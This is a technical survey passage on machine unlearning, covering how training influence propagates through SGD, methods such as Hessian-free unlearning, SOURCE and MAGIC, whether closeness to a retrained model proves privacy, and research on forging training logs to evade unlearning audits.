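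The design would make sense if the pretraining data were exempt from deletion, and Thudi and colleagues suggest pretraining on a public dataset for which nobody will make unlearning requests. Their expansion also allows any starting weights, so the experiments validly test how e relates to the effect of skipping one update. That effect is much smaller than an example's whole influence on a model that has seen it dozens of times.

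The unlearning step also departs from the theory by using the gradient at the trained model's weights instead of the base model's. The two gradients may be similar after long pretraining, since the base model already fits the batch well, but they can be very different when training starts from random weights.

Either way, the correction is probably tiny. One gradient multiplied by the learning rate is about the size of a single SGD step, while the trained and comparison models can drift apart over thousands of steps. If the loss was averaged over the batch, as is usual, the correction would be smaller still, because undoing one step then takes η times the gradient rather than η/b. The verification error may therefore be close to the distance between the two models before any unlearning.

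Thudi and colleagues do not report how far the model was from the comparison model before they added the gradient, so their results cannot show whether adding it brought the two any closer. The correlations could look much the same if it had no effect or even slightly increased the distance. The results for amnesiac unlearning fit this possibility. The formula for e does not depend on the unlearning method, yet it predicts verification error about as well for amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts logged updates, as for the method that adds a fresh gradient. One explanation is that e measures how far apart two similar training runs drift, and that neither correction changes this much.

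Some of the drift is unrelated to the forgotten batch. Thudi and colleagues observe, in their discussion of amnesiac unlearning, that training twice from the same initial weights, with the same batches in the same order, produces significantly different final weights. Measuring the distance between two such runs would show how much of the verification error is noise.

The simplified training also limits how far the results apply. The code used as a starting point reaches 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, but the unpenalised models, trained without momentum, data augmentation or a learning-rate schedule, reached about 77%. Momentum matters most for the theory because it carries part of each gradient into later updates, and the expansion has no terms for a batch's direct contribution after its own step. The restrictions lowered accuracy less in fine-tuning, where DistilBERT still reached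 92%.

### Later extensions

Later papers have mostly extended the formula without repeating the measurements of weight distance. Jia and colleagues used it to predict that gradient ascent works better on pruned networks, and tested the prediction with accuracy and membership inference. Using ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, they averaged the gap between ascent and retraining over four measures. Removing 95% of the weights reduced that average from 7.12 to 6.41 percentage points for forgetting a whole class, and from 4.26 to 3.05 for forgetting a random tenth of the data.

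The improvement for whole classes was uneven. Pruning reduced the gap in forget-set error from 6.9 points to 1.9, but increased the gap in retain-set accuracy from 7.4 to 12.3. Jia and colleagues also ran five epochs of ascent, whereas the formula describes adding back a single gradient. Pruning helped even more with fine-tuning on the retain set, a method the formula does not cover, reducing its average gap for whole classes from 25.8 points to 11.5. Their results are good evidence that pruning can help unlearning, but provide little evidence about whether the formula explains why.

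*The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) adapts the same derivation to remove deleted data's influence on the choice of which weights to prune. It finds that the KL divergence between its corrected networks and networks pruned again from scratch grows as more weights are removed. KL divergence compares probability distributions, so this result does not test the predicted distance between weights either.

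More recent work supports the general idea that curvature affects unlearning. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) compares unlearning performance with the sharpness of the loss, measured by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, and reports strong agreement with its theory. But that theory concerns the stability of trained solutions and is not derived from the expansion around w₀.

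## Tracing influence along the actual training path

The expansion around w₀ loses accuracy as training moves the weights away from w₀. Comparing two training runs step by step avoids this problem because only the distance between the runs has to stay small. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) derived such a comparison two years before Thudi and colleagues published their expansion. Its purpose was to find training examples that harm a model, but the same calculation estimates the weights of a retrained model.

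### How a difference passes from step to step

Suppose one run trains on all the data. A second run starts from the same weights and uses the same batches in the same order, but leaves out the forgotten example x*. Let dₜ be the second run's weights minus the first run's at step t. If the batch at that step does not contain x*, the difference changes only because the two runs compute their gradients at different weights:

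dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − η[∇L(wₜ + dₜ; Bₜ) − ∇L(wₜ; Bₜ)]

When dₜ is small, the bracket is roughly Hₜdₜ, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch at wₜ, the weights that the first run actually reached. This gives

dₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηHₜ) dₜ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If the batch does contain x*, the first run also subtracts that example's gradient and the second does not, which adds a new term:

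dₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηHₜ) dₜ + (η/b) ∇L(wₜ; x*)

The two runs start together, so d₀ = 0. Following the recursion to the end of training, at step T, gives

d_T ≈ Σ (η/b) Pₖ ∇L(wₖ; x*), with Pₖ = (I − ηH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηHₖ₊₁)

The sum covers every step k whose batch contained x*. Each term is a gradient multiplied by one matrix for each later step. Adding d_T to the trained weights gives an estimate of the retrained weights.

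In the one-weight example, with a Hessian of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step multiplies the difference by 0.9. For the points 4, 1, 1, the formula gives −0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.324, exactly the change from retraining. Multiplying out (1 − 0.1)⁴⁹ gives the alternating series from the 50-step run. The factored form needs no cancellation between large terms.

### Leaving out the product

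Amnesiac unlearning, single-gradient unlearning and a step of ascent all replace Pₖ with the identity matrix. They differ in where they take the gradients:

| Method | Weights at which it takes the gradient | Matrix product |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesiac unlearning | Those at each step k | Identity |
| Single-gradient unlearning | w₀ every time | Identity |
| One step of ascent | The final weights | Identity |
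| Full recursion | Those at each step k | Pₖ |

Amnesiac unlearning has the right gradients for x*, but it assumes that nothing happens to an update after the model makes it.

The corrections in the 50-step run did worse than no unlearning because they subtracted 0.3 or 0.4, even though the 49 steps after the 4 had already reduced its influence to 0.4 × 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.002.

Real training revisits each example in every epoch, which renews its influence. If the one-weight model cycles through 4, 1 and 1 for 100 epochs, its weight settles at 1.90, while retraining without the 4 gives a weight of 1. The influence of the 4 levels off at 0.90 because old contributions shrink as fast as new ones arrive. However, the sum of the logged updates for the 4 keeps growing. It reaches 21.7 after 100 epochs, and subtracting that sum would leave the weight at −19.8.

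The product formula is also inexact here. It gives an influence of 0.63 because Hₜ includes the forgotten example whenever that example is in the batch, so the formula shrinks the difference at those steps too, even though the second run never trains on the 4. The error is large because the 4 makes up a third of the data. For one example among 50,000, it would usually be negligible.

Taking several ascent steps does not supply the missing matrices. The first step changes the gradient that the second step uses, so together they move the weights by roughly β(2I + βH)g, where g is the forget set's gradient and H its Hessian. Ascent therefore moves the weights furthest in directions of high curvature, where later training has usually erased the most influence. In the three-step example, the first ascent step lowers the weight by 0.349 and the second by 0.383.

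### When influence grows

Where the curvature is negative, later steps amplify a difference. With a Hessian of −1 and the same learning rate, each step multiplies the difference by 1.1. An initial difference of 0.4 grows to 47 after 50 steps, and adding back the original gradient removes less than 1% of it.

Growth like this cannot continue for long, because the weights eventually leave the region of negative curvature. The linear formula can then fail completely. For example, the loss (w² − 1)²/4 has valleys at −1 and 1 and a ridge between them at 0. If a run starts at −0.005 and the forgotten example's only update moves the weight to 0.005, further training takes the weight to 1. Without the example, training takes it to −1, so an update of 0.01 changes the final weight by 2.

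At first the gap grows by about a tenth per step, as the product predicts. But near the valley at 1 the curvature is 2, so each step multiplies the product by 0.8, shrinking it towards zero. After enough steps, the formula assigns almost no influence to an example that determined where the model ended up. The formula works only while the two runs stay close enough to have similar curvature.

Very high positive curvature also makes the estimated difference grow. If the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2, the factor 1 − ησ falls below −1, and the difference flips sign and gets longer at each step. Qiao and colleagues observed a breakdown of this kind in a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. With 1% of the data removed, the distance between their estimate and the retrained weights was 0.17 at a learning rate of 0.05 and 0.44 at 0.1. At 0.3 it was 122, which made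 the model unusable.

### Computing the product

The matrices are too large to multiply directly, but a program can carry a single vector through them in either direction, with one Hessian-vector product per step. Going forward, it follows the difference caused by one forgotten example and ends with the change in every weight, which gives an unlearned model. Going backward, it starts from one quantity at the end of training, such as the loss on a test example, and finds how every training example affected it. This only predicts how that quantity would change and doesn't produce an unlearned model.

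Hara and colleagues' method saves the batch, learning rate and weights at every step, then retraces training from the end. Storing the weights quickly becomes unmanageable. One copy of ResNet-18 takes up about 0.043 gigabytes, so saving one at every step of a run of 40 epochs with 196 batches each would need about 340 gigabytes. They also tried retracing only the last epoch, which worked about as well as retracing the whole run for finding examples whose removal improved accuracy. However, when they retrained to check those results, they usually left the examples out only in the last of 20 epochs, so those models had already seen them 19 times.

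They ran a stricter test on datasets of 200 examples, small enough that they could retrain the model without each example in turn. They compared the estimated and true effects of removing each example on validation loss using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. For logistic regression, which has a convex loss with no separate valleys, tau was between 0.93 and 0.95 on three datasets. For a network with two layers of eight units, it was 0.75 on one dataset and 0.45 on the other two. A tau of 0.45 means the estimates put about 72% of pairs in the right order.

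The theorems give less assurance than these results. For losses with positive curvature in every direction, Hara and colleagues prove that the true influence is at most a quantity h, but their upper bound on the estimator's error is at least 1.4 times h. The theorem therefore guarantees less for the corrected model than for the original one. For other losses, their error bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, so it is useless for long runs.

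### Hessian-free online unlearning

Qiao and colleagues run the recursion forward for every training example before any deletion request and store the resulting vectors. When a request arrives, they add the relevant vector to the weights. To forget several examples, they add the vectors for each, which ignores any interaction between those examples.

The method is fast because it computes the vectors in advance. Calculating one on request can take longer than retraining. With ResNet-18, the calculation for one example took 85 seconds on a small dataset of faces, while retraining took 77 seconds. On CIFAR-10, the calculation took 185 seconds and retraining took 469.

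For the small convolutional network, with 1,000 training images, preparing all the vectors took 534 seconds. Adding the vectors for 200 separate deletions then took 0.03 seconds in total, while retraining after each deletion would have taken about 690 seconds in total. The preparation therefore saves time overall after roughly 150 requests. Time and storage requirements grow quickly with scale, however. At 0.043 gigabytes per vector, covering all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for ResNet-18 would take about 2.2 terabytes, and at 185 seconds per image the calculation would take 107 days on one processor. Qiao and colleagues suggest storing one vector per user instead of one per example. They also warn that the vectors depend on private data and could leak it, so they suggest that users keep their own vectors.

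The table compares methods for removing 50 examples from ResNet-18. Distances are from the retrained weights, and accuracy is on test data.

| Dataset | Method | Distance | Accuracy | Retrained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Hessian-free | 0.06 | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient ascent | 0.11 | 40.6% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning on the retain set | 2.21 | 79.3% | 79.6% |
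| CelebA faces | Hessian-free | 0.29 | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| CelebA faces | Gradient ascent | 1.13 | 38.0% | 95.7% |
| LFW faces | Hessian-free | 0.33 | 71.9% | 80.9% |
| LFW faces | Gradient ascent | 0.48 | 63.0% | 80.9% |

The Hessian-free method came closest on all three datasets, though it lost nine points of accuracy on LFW, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The comparison is somewhat unfair to gradient ascent, because they ran it until accuracy on the forget set approached that of the retrained model. Only 50 examples were removed, so the original models may already have been very close to the retrained ones, but the results for ResNet-18 do not include that distance. For the smaller network, Qiao and colleagues compared the length of their correction with that of the true change and found that they matched well.

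Their error bound has a weakness similar to that of the earlier theorems. It is proportional to ρᵀ, where ρ is the largest factor by which any single step can stretch a difference. In the strongly convex case they use to compare their method with others, ρ is below 1, so the bound appears to shrink exponentially. But under the same assumptions, the original model's distance from the retrained one shrinks at about the same rate. Their analysis also assumes that the learning rate falls geometrically, which pushes ρ towards 1 as training goes on.

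### Estimating the product from a few checkpoints

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, avoid storing every step with a method called SOURCE. It divides training into segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one. It estimates these averages from a few saved checkpoints, six in their experiments. It also averages over possible data orders, so it does not require a record of exactly when an example appeared.

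Over a segment of K steps, SOURCE multiplies a difference in a direction with curvature σ by

e^(−ηKσ)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, this factor is 0.00005 for a curvature of 1 and 0.90 for a curvature of 0.01. Training therefore erases almost all of a difference in the high-curvature direction but leaves most of it in the low-curvature one, so no single step size for ascent can correct both.

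The formula also shows when single-gradient unlearning is about right. If training forms one segment and the dataset has N examples, SOURCE estimates that removing one of them changes the weights in each direction by the example's average gradient times

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / (Nσ)

In a flat direction, the multiplier is approximately ηK/N. A run of m epochs has K = mN/b steps, so ηK/N equals ηm/b, the step size in single-gradient unlearning. In a steep direction, the multiplier is close to 1/(Nσ), which does not depend on how long training lasted. With the numbers above, the single-gradient step is 5% too long where the curvature is 0.01 and ten times too long where it is 1.

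The steep limit corresponds to a classical influence function, which estimates how the minimum of the loss moves when one example is given slightly less weight. SOURCE therefore connects the single-gradient unlearning approximation, which applies in directions where training has hardly converged, with the influence-function approximation, which applies where it has converged.

An earlier method called Hydra set every Hessian in the product to zero, the same simplification that amnesiac unlearning makes. Bae and colleagues found that an accurate Hessian mattered for good predictions. They tested SOURCE on models with up to 120 million parameters, whereas the largest model they knew of for exact unrolling had 300,000. SOURCE predicted the effects of retraining better than earlier attribution methods, especially for models that had not converged or had trained in several stages. It still approximates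 the Hessian, and it takes several times as much computation as an influence function because it repeats the calculation for each checkpoint.

### Exact derivatives for large models

By 2025, backward calculation through every training step had become practical for much larger models. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced an algorithm called REPLAY and applied it to models with up to two billion parameters. REPLAY saves only some checkpoints and recreates the weights between them by rerunning those training steps (*GUILD*, 2026). This greatly reduces storage but requires more computation. *GUILD* uses REPLAY to guide data collection for imitation learning.

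*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses REPLAY to calculate exactly how a small change in each training example's weight would affect a chosen output. It then extrapolates linearly to predict the effect of removing examples entirely. To test the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same initial parameters and data order, and compared the predicted and actual losses on individual test examples.

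| Method | Model | Data removed | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD-influence | Logistic regression | 1 of 200 examples | 0.93 to 0.95 (Kendall) |
| SGD-influence | Very small network | 1 of 200 examples | 0.45 to 0.75 (Kendall) |
| Hessian-free | Logistic regression | 30% | 0.95 (Spearman) |
| Hessian-free | Small convolutional network | 30% | 0.81 (Spearman) |
| MAGIC | ResNet-9 | 1% | 0.96 (Spearman) |
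| MAGIC | Gemma-2B, fine-tuned | 1% | 0.97 (Spearman) |

Hara and colleagues called their measure SGD-influence. The rows are not directly comparable, since Kendall's tau is usually lower than Spearman's correlation for the same data, and the Hessian-free rows measure changes in loss on the forget set itself. MAGIC's advantage over other attribution methods on the same tasks is clearer. The best of the other methods reached only 0.25 on ResNet-9 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, while those of the other methods needed rescaling.

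The predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, because a straight line fits small removals better than large ones. In the cycling example, likewise, the slope at full weight predicts an influence of 0.63, but removing the 4 entirely changes the result by 0.90.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that small changes to the data weights cause only small changes to the slope. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training procedures are not smooth. A model near the ridge in the two-valley example is an extreme case because a tiny change in the weight of one data point can send it to the other valley. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of initial training were enough to make the rest of the run smooth. However, MAGIC then cannot account for the influence of the data in those first steps, which is a serious gap for unlearning.

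Each test example needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Retraining takes less compute for a single deletion request, but Ilyas and Engstrom can reuse the resulting derivatives to predict the effect of removing any subset. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover these derivatives for many test examples at once.

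### Datamodel matching

*Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) uses predictions of what a retrained model would output to produce an unlearned model. Its method, datamodel matching, fine-tunes the original model until its outputs match the predictions.

A datamodel predicts the output on one input x from the list of examples in the training set S. In its simplest form it is a sum:

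predicted output = c + Σ βᵢ, summed over the examples i in S

Here c is a constant, and βᵢ is the estimated effect of training example i on the output for x. Removing the forget set F subtracts its coefficients, so the target for the unlearned model is

target = original output − Σ βᵢ, summed over the examples i in F

The owner calculates such targets for the forget set and a sample of the retain set, then uses ordinary gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between the model's outputs and the targets.

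Suppose an ordinary cat photo's score for "cat" leads the other classes by 5, and the photo's own coefficient is 0.3. The target is then a lead of 4.7, so fine-tuning hardly changes the prediction. A cat photo mislabelled "chair" might have a lead of 4 for "chair" and a coefficient of 7. Its target is then −3, so the model should stop predicting "chair".

The method avoids working out the change in every weight, but its accuracy is limited by that of its coefficients. The original way to estimate them is to train many models on random subsets of the data and fit the sum to their outputs. Bae and colleagues consider this repeated retraining often impractical for modern networks. Attribution methods that use less compute produce less accurate coefficients, while MAGIC's more accurate ones need a backward pass for every target. Each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training,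 so 1,000 targets would take as much as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. The owner could reuse those coefficients for later requests, but they describe the original run and become less reliable as the total amount of deleted data grows.

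## What closeness to a retrained model proves

Experiments on weight-based unlearning often report the distance between one unlearned model and one retrained model, but exact unlearning is a claim about distributions of models. In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi and colleagues try to connect the two by arguing that a small average verification error keeps the distribution of unlearned weights close to that of retrained weights, so reducing this error also improves many other measures of unlearning.

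### From pairs of runs to distributions

The argument pairs each training run with a copy that starts from the same weights w₀ but leaves out the forgotten example x*. The full run trains for m epochs on n examples, one per step. Each epoch visits the data in random order, so there are (n!)ᵐ equally likely orderings. Deleting x* from an ordering I gives an ordering I′ of the retain set. Every I′ comes from nᵐ orderings, because x* could have been in any of n places in each epoch. Picking I at random and deleting x* therefore makes every I′ equally likely, as in retraining.

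Rounding makes the final weights vary even when the order is fixed. Thudi and colleagues treat this variation as random noise added to the weights w_I that exact arithmetic would give. Retraining on I′ then ends at w_I − d_I plus noise, where d_I is the influence of x* in that ordering. An unlearning method adds an update u_I to the trained weights, so its result differs from the retrained weights by u_I + d_I, apart from the noise. The length of this vector is the verification error for that ordering.

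A probability density describes how concentrated the probability is around each point. If the noise has the same distribution in both runs, the densities of the unlearned and retrained weights have the same shape, and one is shifted by u_I + d_I. Suppose the density never changes by more than L per unit of distance, a property called Lipschitz continuity. The shift then changes its height at any point by at most L times the verification error. Averaging over the orderings gives

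|p″(w) − p′(w)| ≤ L · v, for every w

where p″ is the density of the unlearned weights, p′ is the density of the retrained weights and v is the average verification error.

A bound of the same form holds even if the owner does no unlearning. Setting u_I to zero replaces v with the average length of d_I, the original model's distance from the retrained one. Unlearning improves the bound only if it makes v smaller than that average.

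They also offer a bound for the converse, that similar densities imply a small verification error. The proof treats the average error as the distance between the average weights, but that distance can be much smaller. For example, suppose two orderings are equally likely. Retraining ends at 0 under the first and 1 under the second, while unlearning ends at 1 under the first and 0 under the second. The two distributions are identical, so unlearning is exact, but the verification error is 1 under both orderings.

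### Where the premises fail

The bound assumes a fixed starting point w₀, batches of one example, the same additive noise in both runs, a density with limited slope, and an update that depends only on w₀ and the data order. The fixed starting point is the easiest assumption to relax. If w₀ is random, the bound holds for each possible value and therefore on average, as long as both runs in each pair start from the same w₀.

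Requiring batches of one example is more restrictive, since Thudi and colleagues used batches of 32, 64 and 128 in their experiments on images. Deleting x* from a batch of 64 leaves a batch of 63 partway through the epoch. Ordinary retraining would fill that gap with the next example, which changes every later batch in the epoch. The orderings with x* deleted then no longer match those of retraining, so the proof would need another way to pair the runs, which Thudi and colleagues leave to future work.

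They justify the noise premise by arguing that the noise per step is small and its total should depend only on the number of steps, which hardly changes when x* is removed. Later experiments make this hard to accept for training from random weights. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes two runs that used the same random seed, except that one had a single weight multiplied by 1.001 early in training. After 128 epochs, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test predictions, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with different seeds. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, also found that changing one weight early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge.

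If training amplifies tiny changes this much, rounding does not add small noise with the same distribution to every result. In the two-valley example, rounding can send a run that passes close to the ridge to either −1 or 1, while a run that stays away from the ridge ends in the same valley every time. The distribution of the noise then depends on the data order, and may depend on whether x* is present. The premise that the noise is small and has the same distribution for every run is more plausible for fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues found that sensitivity falls rapidly as training goes on, and that pretrained networks are orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, although more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

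Gaussian noise satisfies the limit on slope, but the value of L is almost meaningless for a large network. A density is a probability divided by a volume, and here the volume has as many dimensions as the model has weights. For a million weights, L is more than 10^600,000 if the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, and less than 10^−399,000 if the standard deviation is 1. Changing the units of the weights could turn one value into the other without making the models any easier or harder to tell apart.

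Single-gradient unlearning satisfies the remaining premise if it uses the gradient at w₀, because the same starting weights and data order always give the same update. Amnesiac unlearning does not satisfy it, because it subtracts logged updates that the noise has already affected. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not apply to amnesiac unlearning, because they saw large differences between identically ordered runs. Those differences also give reason to doubt their treatment of the noise.

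Gradient ascent violates the premise too, because it computes the gradient at the final weights, which include the noise. In the one-weight model, a step of size 0.1 away from the point 4 changes w to 1.1w − 0.4, which stretches the noise by 10%. Even if the step moved the centre of the distribution exactly onto the retrained weight, the distribution would be too wide and its peak about 9% too low, but the bound would wrongly put the difference at zero. The theorem does not cover Thudi and colleagues' image experiments either, since those also used the gradient at the final weights.

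### Why a small density gap does not protect privacy

A limit b on the density gap would not imply a guarantee similar to differential privacy, with ε = 0 and δ = b, even if every premise held. Thudi and colleagues say that it does, though they add that their assumptions about noise rule out a strict guarantee of this kind.

With ε = 0, indistinguishability means that the probability that the final model falls in any given set differs by at most δ between unlearning and retraining. The largest such difference is the total variation distance. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) gives it as half the integral of the absolute difference between the two densities. A small gap between the densities at every point does not guarantee a small distance, because small gaps can add up over a wide region.

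Two distributions can be easy to tell apart even when their densities are close at every point. For example, two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 100 and means 1,000 apart each have a peak density of 0.00399, so their densities never differ by more than 0.004. Yet their total variation distance is 0.9999994. An attacker who has to decide which distribution a number came from, with even odds, can check which side of the midpoint it falls on. The midpoint is five standard deviations from each mean, so this rule fails about once in 3.5 million attempts. If 0.004 were a valid δ, the attacker could be right at most 50.2% of the time.

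The bound L · v comes to 0.024 in this example. It is a true statement about densities, but says almost nothing about whether anyone can tell the models apart. What matters is the size of the shift compared with the noise. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s in every direction, and the other premises hold, then

total variation distance ≤ 0.4 · v/s

This guarantee is real, but it requires a lot of noise. The lowest verification error that Thudi and colleagues reached with DistilBERT without losing accuracy was 0.57. At that error, the formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 23 in every weight to reduce the total variation distance to 1%, which would destroy the model. Accepting a positive ε, as certified methods do, requires less noise.

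Verification error also ignores that retrained models vary more in some directions than in others. An error of 0.1 is easy to detect in a direction where they vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, because the ratio of error to standard deviation is the same as in the example above. But if the error is 1 and the standard deviation is 10, the best attacker would be right only 52% of the time. Thudi and colleagues concede that they have no scale for judging whether a verification error is small enough.

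### Similar weights and similar outputs

People who use a model see its outputs, and Thudi and colleagues argue that models with close weights also have close outputs. For a fixed input, a network's output is a continuous function of its weights, so as the unlearned weights approach the retrained ones, the outputs approach each other. For any finite set of inputs, if the weights are close enough, the outputs differ by at most a constant times the verification error.

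That constant may be very large. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* gives the example of the model f(x) = a·b·x. At x = 1, changing b by 0.01 changes the output by 0.01 if a is 1, but by 10 if a is 1,000. The paper concludes that an arbitrarily small change in weights can cause an arbitrarily large change in outputs. This is true across different models, but for any one model the change in output still shrinks to zero as the change in weights does.

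For deep networks, the same paper cites a theorem that gives an upper limit on the change in the output by compounding the relative changes to the layers. Ignoring a further factor for how strongly each layer can distort its input, the limit for a 16-layer network is 17% if each layer changes by 1%, and about 360% if each changes by 10%. The paper also cites measurements on a 16-layer network in which the actual change grew almost exponentially with the size of the perturbation.

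Networks with very different weights can compute the same function, so the implication does not work in reverse. Suppose a network has two hidden units. The first has an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 2, and the second has an input weight of 3 and an output weight of 5. Swapping the units leaves every output unchanged, because the network adds up their contributions. But the list of weights changes from (1, 3, 2, 5) to (3, 1, 5, 2), a distance of about 5.1. A layer with 512 units has 512! such arrangements. A retrained model that starts from different random weights may arrange its units differently, so a large distance from it is weak evidence that unlearning failed. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) therefore compares the models' output probabilities, raw scores and test accuracy.

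Distance from the retrained model often doesn't distinguish good unlearning methods from bad ones. *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a comparison of methods for image classifiers, found that models were at similar distances from the retrained model but performed very differently. The best method's model was usually no closer to the retrained model than the original model was. However, the methods used different amounts of weight decay, which changes the weights in ways that have little to do with forgetting.

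In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) used several gradient-based methods and ten random seeds to remove one class from a small network trained on handwritten digits. Models with similar weights could make very different predictions on the forget set, and every method could produce models that differed substantially from the retrained reference model. The reference model started from the original model's weights and trained on the retain set, so differently arranged units are unlikely to explain these results. But it had therefore already seen the forget set, unlike a model retrained from scratch.

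*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* defends distance and loss as measures, arguing that many established papers use them and that they correlate strongly with practical privacy risks, such as the success of membership inference. Most of its examples come from linear models or quadratic losses. Those settings have no hidden units to swap, and training usually has a single minimum to approach, so distance is much easier to interpret than in a deep network.

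### Verification error and membership inference

Thudi and colleagues tested the link with membership inference on deep networks and found almost none. They used the privacy risk score, which estimates the probability that an example was in the training data. To calibrate it, they trained a shadow model on half the training set and compared its confidence on those examples with its confidence on unseen ones, separately for each class.

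They then produced 27 sets of three models: an original, a version unlearned with the amnesiac method, and a retrained one. The sets differed in training length, batch size, learning rate and other settings. The correlation between the forgotten example's score on the unlearned model and the verification error was −0.29 for CIFAR-10 and −0.02 for CIFAR-100.

With so few models, these correlations are imprecise. Even if each used all 27 sets, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about −0.60 to 0.10 for the first and from about −0.40 to 0.36 for the second. The data are compatible with no relationship or a moderate one, but not with one as strong as the correlations of 0.8 or more between verification error and unlearning error.

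The test also compared verification error, the distance from the retrained model, with the absolute score. A retrained model can score high on the forgotten example, so there was no strong reason to expect models with low verification error to have low scores. A fairer test would have compared verification error with the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' scores.

Another experiment gives clearer evidence that the two measures can change separately. Adding back a single gradient roughly halved the forgotten example's score on networks trained without the standard-deviation penalty. The penalty greatly reduced verification error but had no consistent effect on the score. One likely reason is that the gradient points in the direction in which the example's loss rises fastest, so a step in that direction can considerably change the model's confidence on the example, even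 if it is too short to change the distance between two models much.

### The same weights from different data

Some of the same researchers soon raised a more basic objection to judging unlearning by a model's weights. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that training on different datasets can produce the same or nearly the same weights. The weights therefore cannot show that the model's owner never used a particular example.

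For example, in the one-weight model with batches of two, the gradient on the batch {4, 1} is w − 2.5, because only the average of the two points matters. The batch {2, 3} has the same average, so it gives the same gradient at every value of w. If an owner trains on {4, 1} and someone later asks for the 4 to be deleted, the existing weight is exactly what training on {2, 3} would have produced.

The objection applies to records of training as well as to finished models. Suppose the owner logs the weights and the batch at every step. An auditor can check the log by recomputing each step and confirming that the result matches the next recorded weights, within a small tolerance because different hardware rounds differently. If the retain set contains a substitute that passes this check for every batch that included x*, the owner can present a log that lists the substitutes. The log passes the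 audit and x* appears nowhere in it, although the owner trained on x* and has not changed the model. Thudi, Jia and their co-authors call this forging.

The argument is against a definition under which a model has unlearned x* if training without x* could have produced its weights. When forging is possible, the original model already meets that definition, so the owner can claim to have unlearned x* by doing nothing, and the same weights would count as both unlearned and not unlearned.

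Near matches are plausible because a step of SGD depends only on the average gradient of its batch. In a large batch, this average is close to the average over the whole data distribution, whichever examples the batch contains. The formal result is that, for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of some larger dataset that a completely separate one can forge. Weights and logs therefore cannot prove in general which data the owner used, but this does not mean that forging is possible for every dataset. For example, if the retain set consists of two 1s, training from a weight of 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 can never take the weight above 1, so a final weight of 1.90 would prove that the owner had used other data.

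In the forging paper, Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning has to be defined by the procedure that produced the model. That procedure must have properties that ensure it removes the example's effect, and the model's owner must give outsiders auditable evidence of having carried it out. Thudi and colleagues compare this with differential privacy, which is also a property of an algorithm and cannot be determined from a single output.

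### How close a match has to be

Later work disputes how easy forging is, which depends a good deal on how much mismatch the check tolerates. The original experiments trained a small network on handwritten digits with a learning rate of 0.01, and the mismatch was around 0.000001 per step for batches of 1,000. Averaging over such a batch divides each example's gradient by 1,000, so an example whose gradient has a length of 0.1 moves the weights by 0.000001, as much as the mismatch. A check that tolerates this much mismatch therefore could not detect whether many well-learned examples were in the batch.

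*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta et al., 2023) examines whether an exact match is possible. It gives conditions that an auditor can check efficiently for a particular step, and proves that when these conditions hold, no other set of samples could have produced the same weights. Every checkpoint sampled in its experiments met the conditions, including some that the earlier method would have classified as forgeable. The paper attributes the disagreement to unstated differences in definitions. It also reports that small mismatches grow during training until the final models are visibly different.

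The growth of the mismatches helps an auditor only if the auditor reruns training from the beginning. An auditor who checks one step at a time restarts from the recorded weights at each step, so the mismatches never accumulate. But a full rerun can also diverge from an honest owner's recorded weights, because rounding errors grow in the same way. The auditor would need to control the arithmetic precisely enough to distinguish rounding errors from the other mismatches.

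In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2025), Suliman, Halimi and colleagues found that existing forgeries are easy to detect because their gradients do not match closely enough. They also point out that real data must take permitted values. Infinitely many batches of arbitrary real numbers may have the same gradient, but an image can contain only pixel values from 0 to 255, so an exact match among valid images is much harder to find. Likewise, if the only permitted values in the one-weight model were 1 and 4, no other batch of two would match {4, 1}.

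Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, put limits on how common near matches can be. Under mild assumptions, they prove that the volume of data points whose gradient is within ε of a target shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

Here ε is the tolerance, not the privacy parameter, d is the number of dimensions in the data, and r counts the directions in which changing the data hardly affects the gradient. If d − r is 10, making the tolerance ten times stricter makes this limit 100,000 times smaller. A randomly drawn example is therefore very unlikely to match. But an owner can search for a match instead of drawing at random, and Dixit and colleagues accept that forging remains possible. They expect the data needed for forging to look unusual enough for statistical tests to detect.

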